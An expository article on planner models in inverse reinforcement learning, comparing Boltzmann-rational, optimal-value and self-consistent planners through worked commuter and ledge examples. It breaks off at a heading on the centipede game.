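# Boltzmann-rational and self-consistent planning models in inverse reinforcement learning

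## Inferring what people want from imperfect choices

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a reward, a number for how good each step is, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. For many tasks, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, nobody knows what reward to write down, and it may be easier to infer it from watching a person do the task. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three algorithms for it.

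Economists had been estimating preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s, under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two fields have arrived at much the same formulas. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and reported route recommendations 16 to 24% better than before.

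How accurate an inferred reward must be depends on its use. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an engineer who only wants a machine to copy a driver can accept a wrong reward if it helps the machine do so, but someone who wants to know what the driver is trying to achieve needs the right one. This second aim depends mostly on the planner, the assumed rule by which a person's wants turn into actions.

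### States, policies and values

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choice. It consists of states (the situations a person can be in), actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action), a reward R(s,a,s′) for taking action a in state s and reaching state s′, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

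Skalse and Abate sketch an example of a traveller with two train routes, which we can make into a small Markov decision process by adding invented numbers. From home, the traveller can take the direct train, which gives a reward of 6 and ends the trip, or ride to a junction, which gives no reward, and change there. At the junction, the train on platform 1 gets her to work early, for a reward of 10, and the train on platform 2 goes the wrong way, for a reward of 0. Either train ends the trip. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

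How good is the junction route? That depends on what she does when she gets to the junction. A Q-value is the expected total reward of taking an action and then continuing in a stated way, and two ways of continuing matter here:

- Q\* assumes that every later choice is optimal. The junction route then has a Q\*-value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, which beats the 6 of the direct train.
- Q^π assumes that later choices follow the policy π. If she is half asleep and finds platform 1 only 60% of the time, the junction route has a Q^π-value of 0.9 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0) = 5.4, and the direct train is the better choice.

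In general, the two satisfy these equations, in which E denotes the average over the possible next states s′:

Q\*(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s′) + γ max_a′ Q\*(s′,a′) ]

Q^π(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s′) + γ Σ_a′ π(a′|s′) Q^π(s′,a′) ]

For a given reward, and in the lower equation a given π, each has exactly one solution.

In the inverse problem, an observer tries to infer a person's reward from a record of the person's actions and the states in which they took them. The observer typically also knows the possible states and actions, the transition probabilities and the discount factor. To infer the reward, the observer has to invert a model of how the person plans, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes.

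### Why perfect rationality fails

The simplest model assumes that people plan perfectly, and Ng and Russell posed the inverse reinforcement learning problem for observed behaviour that is optimal. But people make choices that they themselves admit are suboptimal, for reasons that include weak willpower, preferences that shift over time and poor foresight (Cundy and Filan, 2018, *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

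If we assume that people follow an optimal policy, even one mistake rules out their true reward. An optimal policy gives positive probability only to optimal actions, so any action that is suboptimal under a given reward has probability zero under that reward. The probability of a whole record of choices is a product with one factor for each choice, so a single zero makes the product zero.

Suppose the observer watches the commuter at the junction on ten mornings, and she goes to platform 1 on nine of them and to platform 2 on one. Any reward that makes either platform even slightly better than the other now has probability zero. The observer has to conclude that the two platforms are exactly tied and that the commuter does not care where the train goes, although any bystander would infer that she prefers platform 1. If she eventually tries every action in every state, the only rewards left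 are those that give every policy the same value, such as a reward of zero everywhere.

Rawat and Rust encounter the same problem when they pool data from many people. The optimal action in a state is nearly always unique, so a deterministic model cannot explain why different people in the same observed state typically choose differently. They call this problem statistical degeneracy, and a usable planner has to avoid it by giving every action a nonzero probability.

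### The Boltzmann rule

The standard repair makes better actions more likely without making worse ones impossible. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses action a in state s with probability

π(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ_a′ exp(βQ(s,a′))

The denominator sums over all available actions and only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so a shorter form of the rule is π(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a)). The name comes from statistical physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a system is in a state of a given energy. There are arguments for the exponential over other increasing functions (one treats the apparent noise as circumstances the observer cannot see), but its behaviour is easiest to understand through odds.

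If two actions differ in value by d, a Boltzmann-rational agent is exp(βd) times as likely to choose the better one as the worse one, regardless of which other actions are available. This is because the two probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels when one is divided by the other.

Now let one action be worth 1 and the other 0:

| β | Odds in favour of the better action | Chance of choosing it |
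|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) calls β a rationality coefficient. When β is 0, the choice is uniformly random, and as β goes to infinity, all the probability moves to the optimal actions. It is harder to say whether behaviour can reveal a person's β. Notation also varies in the literature. Ramachandran and Amir, whose method is described below, write α for β, while Rawat and Rust use β for the discount factor.

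The odds formula assumes that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. At β = 1, the commuter picks the worse of two actions 27% of the time if their values differ by 1, and 0.7% of the time if they differ by 5. The formula does not fit someone who errs at a fixed rate whatever the stakes, or someone who makes the same serious mistake every day.

A person can also be more likely to choose the best action than any other single action, yet usually fail to choose it when there are many alternatives. With one action worth 1, nine worth 0 and β = 1, the best action is 2.7 times as likely as each of the others, but the person chooses it only 23% of the time.

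### From choices to rewards by Bayes' rule

With a probability for every choice, the inverse problem becomes an ordinary problem of inference. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a reward R in the light of the behaviour:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

The last factor, the prior, is how plausible R was before any behaviour was observed. The factor before it, the likelihood, is how probable the observed behaviour would be if R were the person's reward, and it comes entirely from the planner. If the policy does not change over time, the likelihood is the product of π(a|s) over all recorded choices, where π is the policy the planner produces from R.

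*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced this approach, using a Boltzmann likelihood in Q\*. It removed the need to assume an infallible expert. However, it takes a lot of computation, because each candidate reward has its own Q-values and the observer has to solve a planning problem to get them.

The ten mornings at the junction make a small enough case to do by hand. Let the observer consider three rewards, equally plausible at the start. In one, platform 1 is worth 1 and platform 2 is worth 0. In another, both are worth 0. In the last, platform 2 is worth 1 and platform 1 is worth 0. At β = 1, nine choices of platform 1 and one of platform 2 have a likelihood of 0.731⁹ × 0.269, or about 0.016, if she prefers platform 1. If she is indifferent the likelihood is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The rest is arithmetic:

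| β | Prefers platform 1 | Indifferent | Prefers platform 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 94% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 87% | 13% | practically 0 |
| Infinity | 0 | 100% | 0 |

At β = 0 her choices carry no information, so the observer's prior doesn't change. At β = 1 the observer reaches the sensible conclusion. At β = 5 the one slip counts for more, because a person that reliable would hardly ever make it. As β approaches infinity, the slip overrides the other nine mornings, and the observer reaches the same conclusion as under perfect rationality. Her behaviour is the same in every row, so the differences come only from the planner model.

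A Bayesian observer's inferences are only as good as the planning model in its likelihood. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if the Boltzmann model cannot explain what people do when the reward is known, inverting it cannot recover the right reward when the reward is unknown. Skalse and Abate add that a full account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science, so every planner used in practice is wrong to some degree.

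The prior also affects the inferred reward. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior concentrated near zero if most states probably carry almost no reward, and one with peaks at both the low and the high end if a few states are goals. They also explain why the answer should be a distribution over rewards. In their example, an expert keeps returning to a state where one action leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to two others with probability 0.3 each. The expert may value that state or either of the other two, and the policy would look the same in all three cases.

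### Rewards that no choice can separate

More data would not always help. Some rewards are different as lists of numbers and yet give exactly the same behaviour, and the most important family of them comes from potential shaping. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and change the reward to

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which becomes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) after discounting. The two Φ(s₁) terms cancel, and the same happens at every later state, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The return of every path from the same state therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Every Q-value in state s falls by Φ(s), which leaves the gaps between actions unchanged. Since the Boltzmann rule depends only on those gaps, the choice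 probabilities don't change either.

In the commuter's case, suppose the junction has a potential of 5 and everything else has a potential of 0. The ride to the junction now brings a reward of 4.5, platform 1 brings 5 and platform 2 brings −5. Her total discounted reward is still 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 through platform 1 and 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0 through platform 2. An observer therefore can't rule out that she likes the junction itself, however many mornings they watch her choose a platform.

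Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that potential shaping preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that no other change, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, is guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about the process. Skalse and Abate find a little more freedom when the transition probabilities are fixed, because the rewards for an action's possible outcomes can also change as long as their expected value stays the same.

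This ambiguity is mostly not a problem for choosing actions. Skalse and colleagues argue that ambiguity does no harm when all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the application at hand. Potential shaping meets this condition for anyone who wants an optimal route, even on a railway with different trains, provided that the discount factor stays the same. The ambiguity does matter to anyone who wants to interpret the individual rewards as a description of what the commuter enjoys.

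### Which value goes into the rule

The Boltzmann rule, as it stands, has a gap in it. It needs a Q-value, and the commuter's example already contains two. At the junction they agree, because no decisions remain after that one. At home they do not: Q\* favours the junction route and Q^π, for the sleepy commuter, favours the direct train. There is also a third candidate, which needs the notion of entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. The entropy of a choice in state s is

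H(π(s)) = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s)

Entropy, measured with natural logarithms, is 0.69 for an even split, the maximum for two actions. It is 0.58 for a 73% to 27% split, 0.04 for a 99.3% to 0.7% split, and 0 when one action is certain.

That gives three answers to the question of which Q to use:

- The optimal-value planner uses Q\*, as if every later choice were going to be the best one.
- The self-consistent planner uses Q^π, where π is its own noisy policy.
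- The soft planner uses a Q-value that includes a bonus, 1/β times the entropy, for every later choice.

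## Noise around an optimal plan

The optimal-value planner puts Q\* into the Boltzmann rule:

π(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ\*(s,a))

A person who follows the Boltzmann-rational model measures every action against the best possible plan, then chooses noisily. At home, the commuter compares a value of 9 for the junction route with 6 for the direct train. At β = 1, the odds in favor of the junction route are exp(3), or about 20 to 1, so she takes it on 95% of mornings, and once at the junction she almost always chooses platform 1. At β = 0.1, she takes the junction route 57% of the time and, once there, chooses platform 1 73% of the time.

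This is the planner in Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 method, and Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) still treat it as the standard model in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Ramachandran and Amir argued that someone who wants as much total reward as possible looks for the action with the highest Q\*, so a higher Q\* should make an action more likely, and more so for a more competent person. They also assumed that the person's policy stays fixed and that the person doesn't take actions just to explore. Many formulas would fit these assumptions, and they chose the exponential because it was easy to reason with, but there are better reasons to use it.

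### Why an exponential

In 1959 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on which other options are available, an axiom called independence of irrelevant alternatives. It excludes some familiar rules, such as taking the best option 90% of the time and otherwise picking at random from all the options. If only a and b are available and a is better, this rule gives odds of 19 to 1 for a over b. Adding a still better option c makes a and b equally likely.

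Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, strengthens the axiom so that the odds depend only on the difference in value between the two options. Only the exponential then survives. Suppose a difference of 1 gives odds of 3 to 1, and let a, b and c be worth 2, 1 and 0. Then a is 3 times as likely as b, and b is 3 times as likely as c, so a must be 9 times as likely as c. A difference of 2 therefore gives odds of 9 to 1, and a difference of 3 gives 27 to 1. If ψ(d) stands for the odds at a difference of d, the general condition is

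ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂)

and the only increasing functions that satisfy it are ψ(d) = exp(βd) with β above 0. The argument needs at least three options, because with two there is no chain of odds to keep consistent. Luce wanted to describe how people choose, whereas Pitis asks how an artificial agent should choose, and adds further axioms that yield the soft planner's entropy bonus.

A different argument does without mistakes altogether. Perhaps the commuter always takes the option that is best for her on the day, but the observer cannot see everything that matters to her, such as a heavy bag or a friend on the other platform. Let option a have a total score of u = βQ(a) + ε, where the hidden part ε is independent for each option and follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. The probability that a Gumbel variable falls below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Option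 a wins if every rival scores below u, so we multiply the density of a's own score by the probability of that and add up over all u:

P(a) = ∫ e^(βQ(a)) e^(−u) exp(−Z e^(−u)) du = e^(βQ(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ_b e^(βQ(b))

This is the Boltzmann rule. Pitis reports a converse that Yellott proved in 1977: if the hidden parts are additive, independent and identically distributed, and there are at least three options, only Gumbel noise satisfies Luce's axiom. On this reading, β reflects how much the observer is missing, because the hidden part of an option's value has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β.

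Ortega and Braun argued in 2013 that a Boltzmann policy is also the best one for somebody with a limited budget for thinking. In Cundy and Filan's summary, the person starts out indifferent between the actions and has to spend energy to find out which are good. Pitis gives the usual formula, in which the person maximises

Σ_a π(a)Q(a) − (1/β) Σ_a π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a))

Here π₀ is what the person would do without thinking, the second sum measures how far the person departs from that default, and 1/β is the weight of the penalty for departing from it. The solution is π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(βQ(a)), which is the Boltzmann rule if the default is uniform.

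Suppose a planner chooses between two options worth 1 and 0, with β = 1 and a uniform default. Following the default gives an expected reward of 0.5 with no penalty. Always choosing the better option gives a reward of 1, but the penalty for departing from the default is 0.69, which leaves 0.31. Choosing the better option 73% of the time gives an expected reward of 0.73 and a penalty of 0.11, which leaves 0.62, the highest net value possible. If the default is not uniform, behaviour reflects habit as well as preference, and an observer who assumes a uniform default will mistake habit for preference.

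All of these arguments concern a single choice between options whose values are already settled. They support the exponential, but not the use of Q\* in it. The hidden-circumstances argument counts against Q\*. If the commuter knows that she will have new reasons to prefer one platform or the other when she reaches the junction, and that she can act on them, the junction is worth more to her than Q\* implies. Including this extra value at every future choice leads to the soft planner. The reasons for using Q\* are mostly practical.

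### PolicyWalk

Each reward has only one Q\* because the discount factor is below 1. Suppose γ = 0.9 and two guesses at the Q-values differ by at most 10. Applying the equation for Q\* to both leaves them at most 9 apart, because taking the maximum over actions can't increase the largest difference and discounting multiplies it by 0.9. Applying it again leaves them at most 8.1 apart, and further repetition shrinks the difference towards zero. The equation leaves any solution unchanged, so two different solutions would stay the same distance apart, which is impossible.

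Each reward therefore gives one policy, and the likelihood of any record of behaviour is defined. Repeating the update, known as value iteration, is a standard way to compute Q\*, so an observer can use ordinary planning software. Since β does not appear in the equation for Q\*, comparing ten values of β takes no more planning than trying one. Skalse and Abate have proved theorems on how robust this planner is to error.

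Ramachandran and Amir turned the planner into a working method with PolicyWalk, an algorithm that wanders through the possible rewards and spends most of its time at the plausible ones. It treats a reward as a list of numbers, one for each state, on a grid with a fixed spacing. It runs as follows:

1. Start from a random reward and compute its optimal policy.
2. Propose a new reward by picking a neighbouring point on the grid at random.
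3. Solve for Q\*. First compute the Q-values of the current policy under the new reward, which only takes linear equations. If no action beats the one the policy recommends, the policy is still optimal and these values are Q\*. If some action does, resume planning from the old policy, which usually takes only a few steps because the reward has hardly changed.
4. Score the new reward by multiplying its prior probability by the Boltzmann likelihood of the observed behaviour.
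5. If the new score is at least as high as the old one, accept the new reward. If it is lower, accept with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old one, and otherwise stay put.
6. Note the current reward and go back to step 2.

The ten mornings at the junction show why this works. At β = 1, the commuter's choices were about 16 times as likely if she prefers platform 1 as if she is indifferent. With equal priors, the algorithm always accepts a move from "indifferent" to "prefers platform 1" but accepts the reverse move only 6% of the time. In the long run it spends about 16 times as long at "prefers platform 1" as at "indifferent", which matches the odds given by Bayes' rule. The algorithm never has to add up the scores of all possible rewards, which would be infeasible on a large grid.

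The result is a long list of candidate rewards. Their average is the single estimate with the lowest expected squared error. Ramachandran and Amir also show that someone acting for the person should follow the optimal policy for the average reward. The value of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average value across the candidates equals its value under the average reward.

Ramachandran and Amir's original formula wrongly treats the denominators of the Boltzmann rule as a constant that cancels between two rewards. The denominators contain Q\*, so they change with the reward. Suppose one candidate reward makes platform 1 worth 1 and platform 2 worth 0, and another makes both worth 1. Over the ten mornings, the commuter's choices have a total Q\* of 9 under the first reward and 10 under the second. Without the denominators, the observer would favour the second reward, under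 which she has no preference between platforms, simply because it assigns higher values. Bajgar and colleagues write the denominators out, as any working version should.

Ramachandran and Amir use the same simplification to prove that PolicyWalk converges quickly, in a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of states. The proof also requires the largest possible reward to shrink as states are added. With β fixed, this keeps the evidence weak, because the whole record can shift the odds between two rewards only by a bounded factor. The guarantee therefore has little bearing on cases where the behaviour is very informative.

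The experiments are more encouraging. Ramachandran and Amir simulated agents in random decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states. One kind of agent had learned by trial and error but stopped short of the optimal policy, and the other looked only a fixed number of steps ahead. Neither was Boltzmann-rational, yet Ramachandran and Amir's method inferred rewards substantially closer to the truth than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm. That algorithm was a weak baseline, since it is designed for optimal demonstrators.

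PolicyWalk's main weakness is the cost of step 3 on large problems. Later methods avoid it by working backwards, because it's much easier to get from Q\* to the reward than the other way round:

R(s,a) = Q\*(s,a) − γ E[ max_a′ Q\*(s′,a′) ]

This gives 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 for the commuter's ride to the junction, which is correct. An algorithm can therefore propose Q-values, score the behaviour with them directly, and compute the reward in one step. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced a sampler of this kind that scales better than PolicyWalk. Bajgar and colleagues replaced sampling with a neural network that outputs an approximate distribution over Q\*, and applied it to two Atari games. They describe it as the first Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning method to learn from raw pixels.

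### How people read goals from movement

Around the same time, psychologists were using a very similar model to explain how people guess what somebody else is trying to do. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) proposed that observers have a mental model of noisy planning and invert it with Bayes' rule. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested the idea in three experiments.

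The participants watched animated dots, which the instructions called intelligent aliens, move around a grid with walls and up to three marked goals. In the model, every step costs the alien something until it reaches its goal, and the alien chooses steps by a Boltzmann rule. The experimenters asked for a different judgement each time:

- In the first experiment, 16 people saw part of a path and rated how likely each goal was.
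- In the second, 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had had in mind at an earlier point.
- In the third, 23 people saw an alien's previous routes and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point.

Baker and colleagues compared versions of the model that differed in the goals they allowed, along with a rule of thumb that the alien is heading for whatever it last moved towards. The correlations with people's average judgements were:

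| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Rule of thumb | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best version in each column fits very well, although no single version is best throughout. In the first experiment, the rule of thumb does nearly as well as the best planning model because most paths point at only one goal. The planning models do better in harder cases. When an alien walked around a wall that had a gap in it, and its latest steps fitted goals A and B equally well, participants rated A almost twice as likely as B. An alien that wanted B would have gone through the gap. Unlike the rule of thumb, the planning models reproduce this inference.

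A model with one fixed goal has to treat every detour as noise, and in the first experiment it fit best at β = 0.5. When the goal could change, the best fit was at β = 2, which implies less noise, so how erratic someone looks depends partly on which goals the observer considers.

These experiments measured how people interpret behaviour, not how they behave. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may in fact navigate near-optimally, but also that our mental models of other people may be simpler than the people themselves. The results do not favour Q\* in particular. In the 2007 paper's formula, an action's value depends on what follows if the alien continues with its own noisy policy, so the alien is a self-consistent planner. The main text of the 2009 article mentions only "expected value", which could mean either Q\* or the value under the noisy policy.

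### Mistakes now but none later

The choice between those two values matters because the optimal-value planner's assumptions fit together badly. It assumes that the person may make a mistake now but values each action as if they will make none later.

Suppose the commuter's junction route has five changes instead of one. She earns 9 if she gets all five right and nothing if she takes a wrong train at any of them, which ends the trip. The direct train still earns 6. With no discounting and β set to 0.2, she picks the right train at each change 86% of the time. She therefore gets all five right only 47% of the time, so the route's expected reward is about 4.2. But the planner values the route at 9, because it plans as if she will make no mistakes, and so it has her choose the route over the direct train 65% of the time.

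An observer who relies on this planner can mistake caution for preference. If the commuter knows how often she misses a connection, she will usually take the direct train. The observer assumes she never misses one, and so has to conclude that she likes the direct train more, or cares less about getting to work early, than she really does.

One reply is that the optimal planner may be an accurate model of some people. Many people plan without allowing for their own mistakes, and if the commuter does too, Q\* describes her better than a value that accounts for her mistakes. The formula can't show whether she does, because that depends on her psychology.

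Another reply is that the inconsistency is often harmless. At β = 1, the commuter picks the right train at each change 99.99% of the time, and the five-change route is worth 8.99 instead of 9. The problem is confined to people who are fairly unreliable and face many later chances to go wrong, but for them it is serious. Cundy and Filan, who described both planners, based their own model of human planning on the self-consistent one.

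### The red bus and the blue bus

The other well-known objection applies to the Boltzmann rule no matter which values it uses. Suppose a commuter values driving and taking a red bus equally, so she does each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. The rule now gives each option a probability of one third, so her predicted chance of taking a bus rises from 50% to 67%. A more sensible prediction is 50% for the car and 25% for each bus.

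Pitis traces this objection to Debreu in 1960 and gives a modern version in which a chatbot chooses between 11 equally good responses, ten of them paraphrases of each other. The rule gives the ten paraphrases together 91% of the probability and the one distinct response 9%.

In the inverse problem, the error leads an observer to infer a false preference. If the commuter drives half the time and takes each bus a quarter of the time, an observer who assumes β = 1 will infer that she values the car 0.69 more than either bus. If the blue bus stops running, the observer will expect her to drive 67% of the time, but she will still drive 50% of the time.

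This problem arises because the Boltzmann rule obeys independence of irrelevant alternatives, the same axiom that singled out its exponential form. Cundy and Filan list the axiom among the principles that the rule violates, but Pitis proves that the rule satisfies it. The axiom is unreasonable when options are near-copies, because a new blue bus should take its passengers mainly from the red bus, not equally from every other option.

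Describing the choice differently sometimes fixes the problem. If the commuter first decides between car and bus and picks a colour at the bus stop, then the Q\*-value of "bus" is the value of the best bus, which doesn't go up when there are two buses. The optimal-value planner then gives the sensible answer of 50% for the car and 25% for each bus. But the prediction now depends on how the modeller happened to divide up the decision.

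Nested logit, which McFadden developed in the 1970s, makes the grouping explicit. The modeller sorts similar options into nests. Within nest k, the person follows the Boltzmann rule with a parameter β_k of its own, and the probability of choosing the nest at all is

P(k) ∝ exp( (μ/β_k) log Σ_(a in k) exp(β_k Q(a)) )

where μ governs how readily people switch between nests. If μ equals β_k in every nest, this is the ordinary Boltzmann rule. Let the car and both buses be worth 0, and let μ be 1. With a β_k of 1 for the buses, they get 67% between them, as before. With a β_k of 10 they get 52%, and as β_k rises further their share approaches 50%.

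The drawback of nesting is that someone has to decide which options belong together and estimate another parameter for each nest. Grouping is easy for buses of different colours but harder in a large decision process, where two actions may look different and lead to almost the same state.

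## A planner who foresees its own mistakes

The self-consistent planner removes the mismatch between mistakes now and none later. It values each action as if the person will keep choosing exactly as noisily as they choose now:

π(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ^π(s,a))

V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Q^π(s,a)

Here V^π(s), the value of being in state s, is the average of the Q-values weighted by how often the person takes each action. The optimal-value planner uses only the largest Q-value.

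The definition is circular because the policy depends on the Q-values, and the Q-values depend on what the person will do later, which is the policy. The formula can therefore be used to check a policy, but it doesn't provide a way to find one. To check a policy, we compute its Q-values and apply the Boltzmann rule to them. If this gives back the same policy, the policy is a fixed point of the procedure and is self-consistent.

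An optimal policy that always picks the single best action fails this test at any finite β, because the Boltzmann rule turns its Q-values, Q\*, into a noisy policy. The optimal-value planner stops after this one round. But the noisy policy has lower Q-values than Q\* wherever later mistakes are possible, so another round usually gives a different policy.

### The ledge

Suppose a walker comes to a fork. The safe path gives a reward of 8. The risky path gives no reward itself but leads to a ledge, where the walker gets 10 for continuing and −10 for slipping. Rewards are not discounted, and β is 0.1.

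Nothing happens after the ledge, so the values there are 10 and −10. The odds of stepping on are exp(0.1 × 20), about 7.4 to 1, a probability of 0.88. The ledge is therefore worth 0.88 × 10 − 0.12 × 10, or about 7.6. A self-consistent walker at the fork compares 7.6 with 8 and takes the risky path with probability 0.49, while an optimal-value walker compares 10 with 8 and takes it with probability 0.55.

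The two walkers slip equally often once they reach the ledge. They differ only at the fork, and by so little that an observer would need several hundred walks to tell them apart. Still, they lean in opposite directions, and the gap changes with β:

| β | Steps on at the ledge | Value of the ledge | Risky path, self-consistent | Risky path, optimal-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 73% | 4.6 | 46% | 52% |
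| 0.1 | 88% | 7.6 | 49% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 9.6 | 58% | 60% |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 10.0 | 73% | 73% |

This looks like prudence, because the walker keeps away from ledges only if it is unsteady. But the walker cares only about average reward, so it isn't averse to risk. The optimal-value planner, which uses Q\*, also accounts for bad luck. If wind blew 12% of walkers off the ledge whatever they did, that planner would value the ledge at 7.6 too. The two planners differ only in how they treat the walker's own errors, so they are equally cautious if a modeller includes slipping in the transition probabilities, as something that happens to the walker.

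The prudence is also odd in one respect. Make the fall ten times worse, so that slipping pays −100. The odds of stepping on rise to about 60,000 to 1, the ledge is worth almost exactly 10, and the self-consistent walker now takes the risky path 55% of the time. A deadlier drop has made the walker bolder. This happens because, beyond a certain point, the Boltzmann rule makes mistakes rarer faster than they become more costly. With two options whose values differ by d, noise lowers the average value below the better option by

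d / (1 + exp(βd))

which is never more than about 0.28/β and shrinks towards zero when d is large. Most people would presumably be more careful at the fork if the drop were worse, and this planner can't reproduce that.

### Why a last choice makes the policy unique

The ledge was easy to solve because we could begin at the end. The same method works for any problem with a finite horizon, meaning a fixed limit on the number of choices. Let t be the number of choices left, and set V₀(s) = 0 for every state, since nothing more can be earned after the last choice. Then compute, for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

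Q_t(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s′) + γV_(t−1)(s′) ]

π_t(a|s) = exp(βQ_t(s,a)) / Σ_a′ exp(βQ_t(s,a′))

V_t(s) = Σ_a π_t(a|s) Q_t(s,a)

Backward induction proves that this setting has exactly one self-consistent policy. With one choice left, Q₁ is the expected immediate reward, which doesn't depend on the policy, so the Boltzmann rule gives exactly one π₁ and hence one V₁. Now suppose that V_(t−1) is unique. Q_t depends only on the reward, the transition probabilities and V_(t−1), none of which depends on what the person does with t choices left. Q_t is therefore unique, and so are π_t and V_t. By induction, this holds up to the full horizon.

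Each policy depends only on the values of later choices, so the dependence between policies and values is not circular. The proof does not need a discount factor below 1, but it allows the person to behave differently in the same state depending on how many choices remain. It also covers problems without a fixed horizon if no state can occur twice, as on the commuter's railway. If the person can keep returning to the same state forever, there is no last choice to start from, and *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2017) gives a small example with two fixed points.

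With a finite horizon, the self-consistent planner takes about as much computation as the optimal-value planner, because it only replaces a maximum with a weighted average. But its value calculation depends on β, so an observer has to rerun the planner for each β they try.

### How foresight can make a planner careless

The commuter's route with five changes, which pays 9 for a faultless trip and nothing otherwise, against 6 for the direct train, brings out a less obvious effect. At β = 0.2, the optimal-value commuter is equally reliable at every change. The self-consistent commuter matches her only at the last one:

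| Change | Optimal-value | Self-consistent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 67% |
| 2 | 86% | 73% |
| 3 | 86% | 78% |
| 4 | 86% | 82% |
| 5 | 86% | 86% |

The right train is worth 9 at the fifth and last change but only 7.7 at the fourth, because she may still go wrong at the fifth. She therefore has less to lose at the fourth change and makes more mistakes there. This effect grows with each earlier change. She gets all five right 27% of the time, compared with 47% for the optimal-value commuter, and the whole route is worth 2.4 to her.

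The commuter who foresees her own mistakes takes the route on 33% of mornings instead of 65%. But her carelessness on the way cancels out the benefit of her caution at home, and both commuters earn about 4.83 on average. Allowing for its own mistakes therefore doesn't necessarily help a Boltzmann planner.

### One person as several players

Game theorists worked out the same idea for several players before anyone used it to infer rewards. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player chooses better actions more often than worse ones, given beliefs about what the others will do. Those beliefs match the others' actual choice probabilities. The usual version uses the exponential rule, with a precision parameter λ that corresponds to β.

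McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, extended quantal response equilibrium to games in which players move in sequence. They called the result an agent quantal response equilibrium because it applies the idea to the agent normal form. *Heterogeneous Agent Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Rampal and Stragliotto, 2023) describes this form as treating each player at each move as a different player.

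When a game involves only one person, the walker at the fork and the walker at the ledge can be treated as two players who have the same interests but don't control each other. The walker at the fork expects the walker at the ledge to slip 12% of the time, and makes a noisy choice based on that expectation. The conditions for equilibrium are then the two equations of the self-consistent planner. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) describes how to solve games in which everyone sees all earlier moves, by starting with the last player, computing that player's noisy choice, using it to value the previous player's options, and continuing back to the start. When the players are all one person at different points, this is the backward induction described above.

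The predictions therefore depend on how the decision is laid out. Suppose the walker has to choose a complete plan at the fork from three options: the safe path for 8, the risky path and a clean step for 10, or the risky path and a slip for −10. At β = 0.1, the Boltzmann rule now predicts that the walker takes the risky path 58% of the time, up from 49%, although the available outcomes are the same. In traditional game theory, such rearrangements should make no difference. McKelvey and Palfrey report that their equilibrium systematically breaks this principle, and that the predicted differences agree with some experiments that Schotter and others published in 1994. The dependence on layout is an advantage for modelling people who do choose differently when a decision comes in stages.

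#### The centipede game

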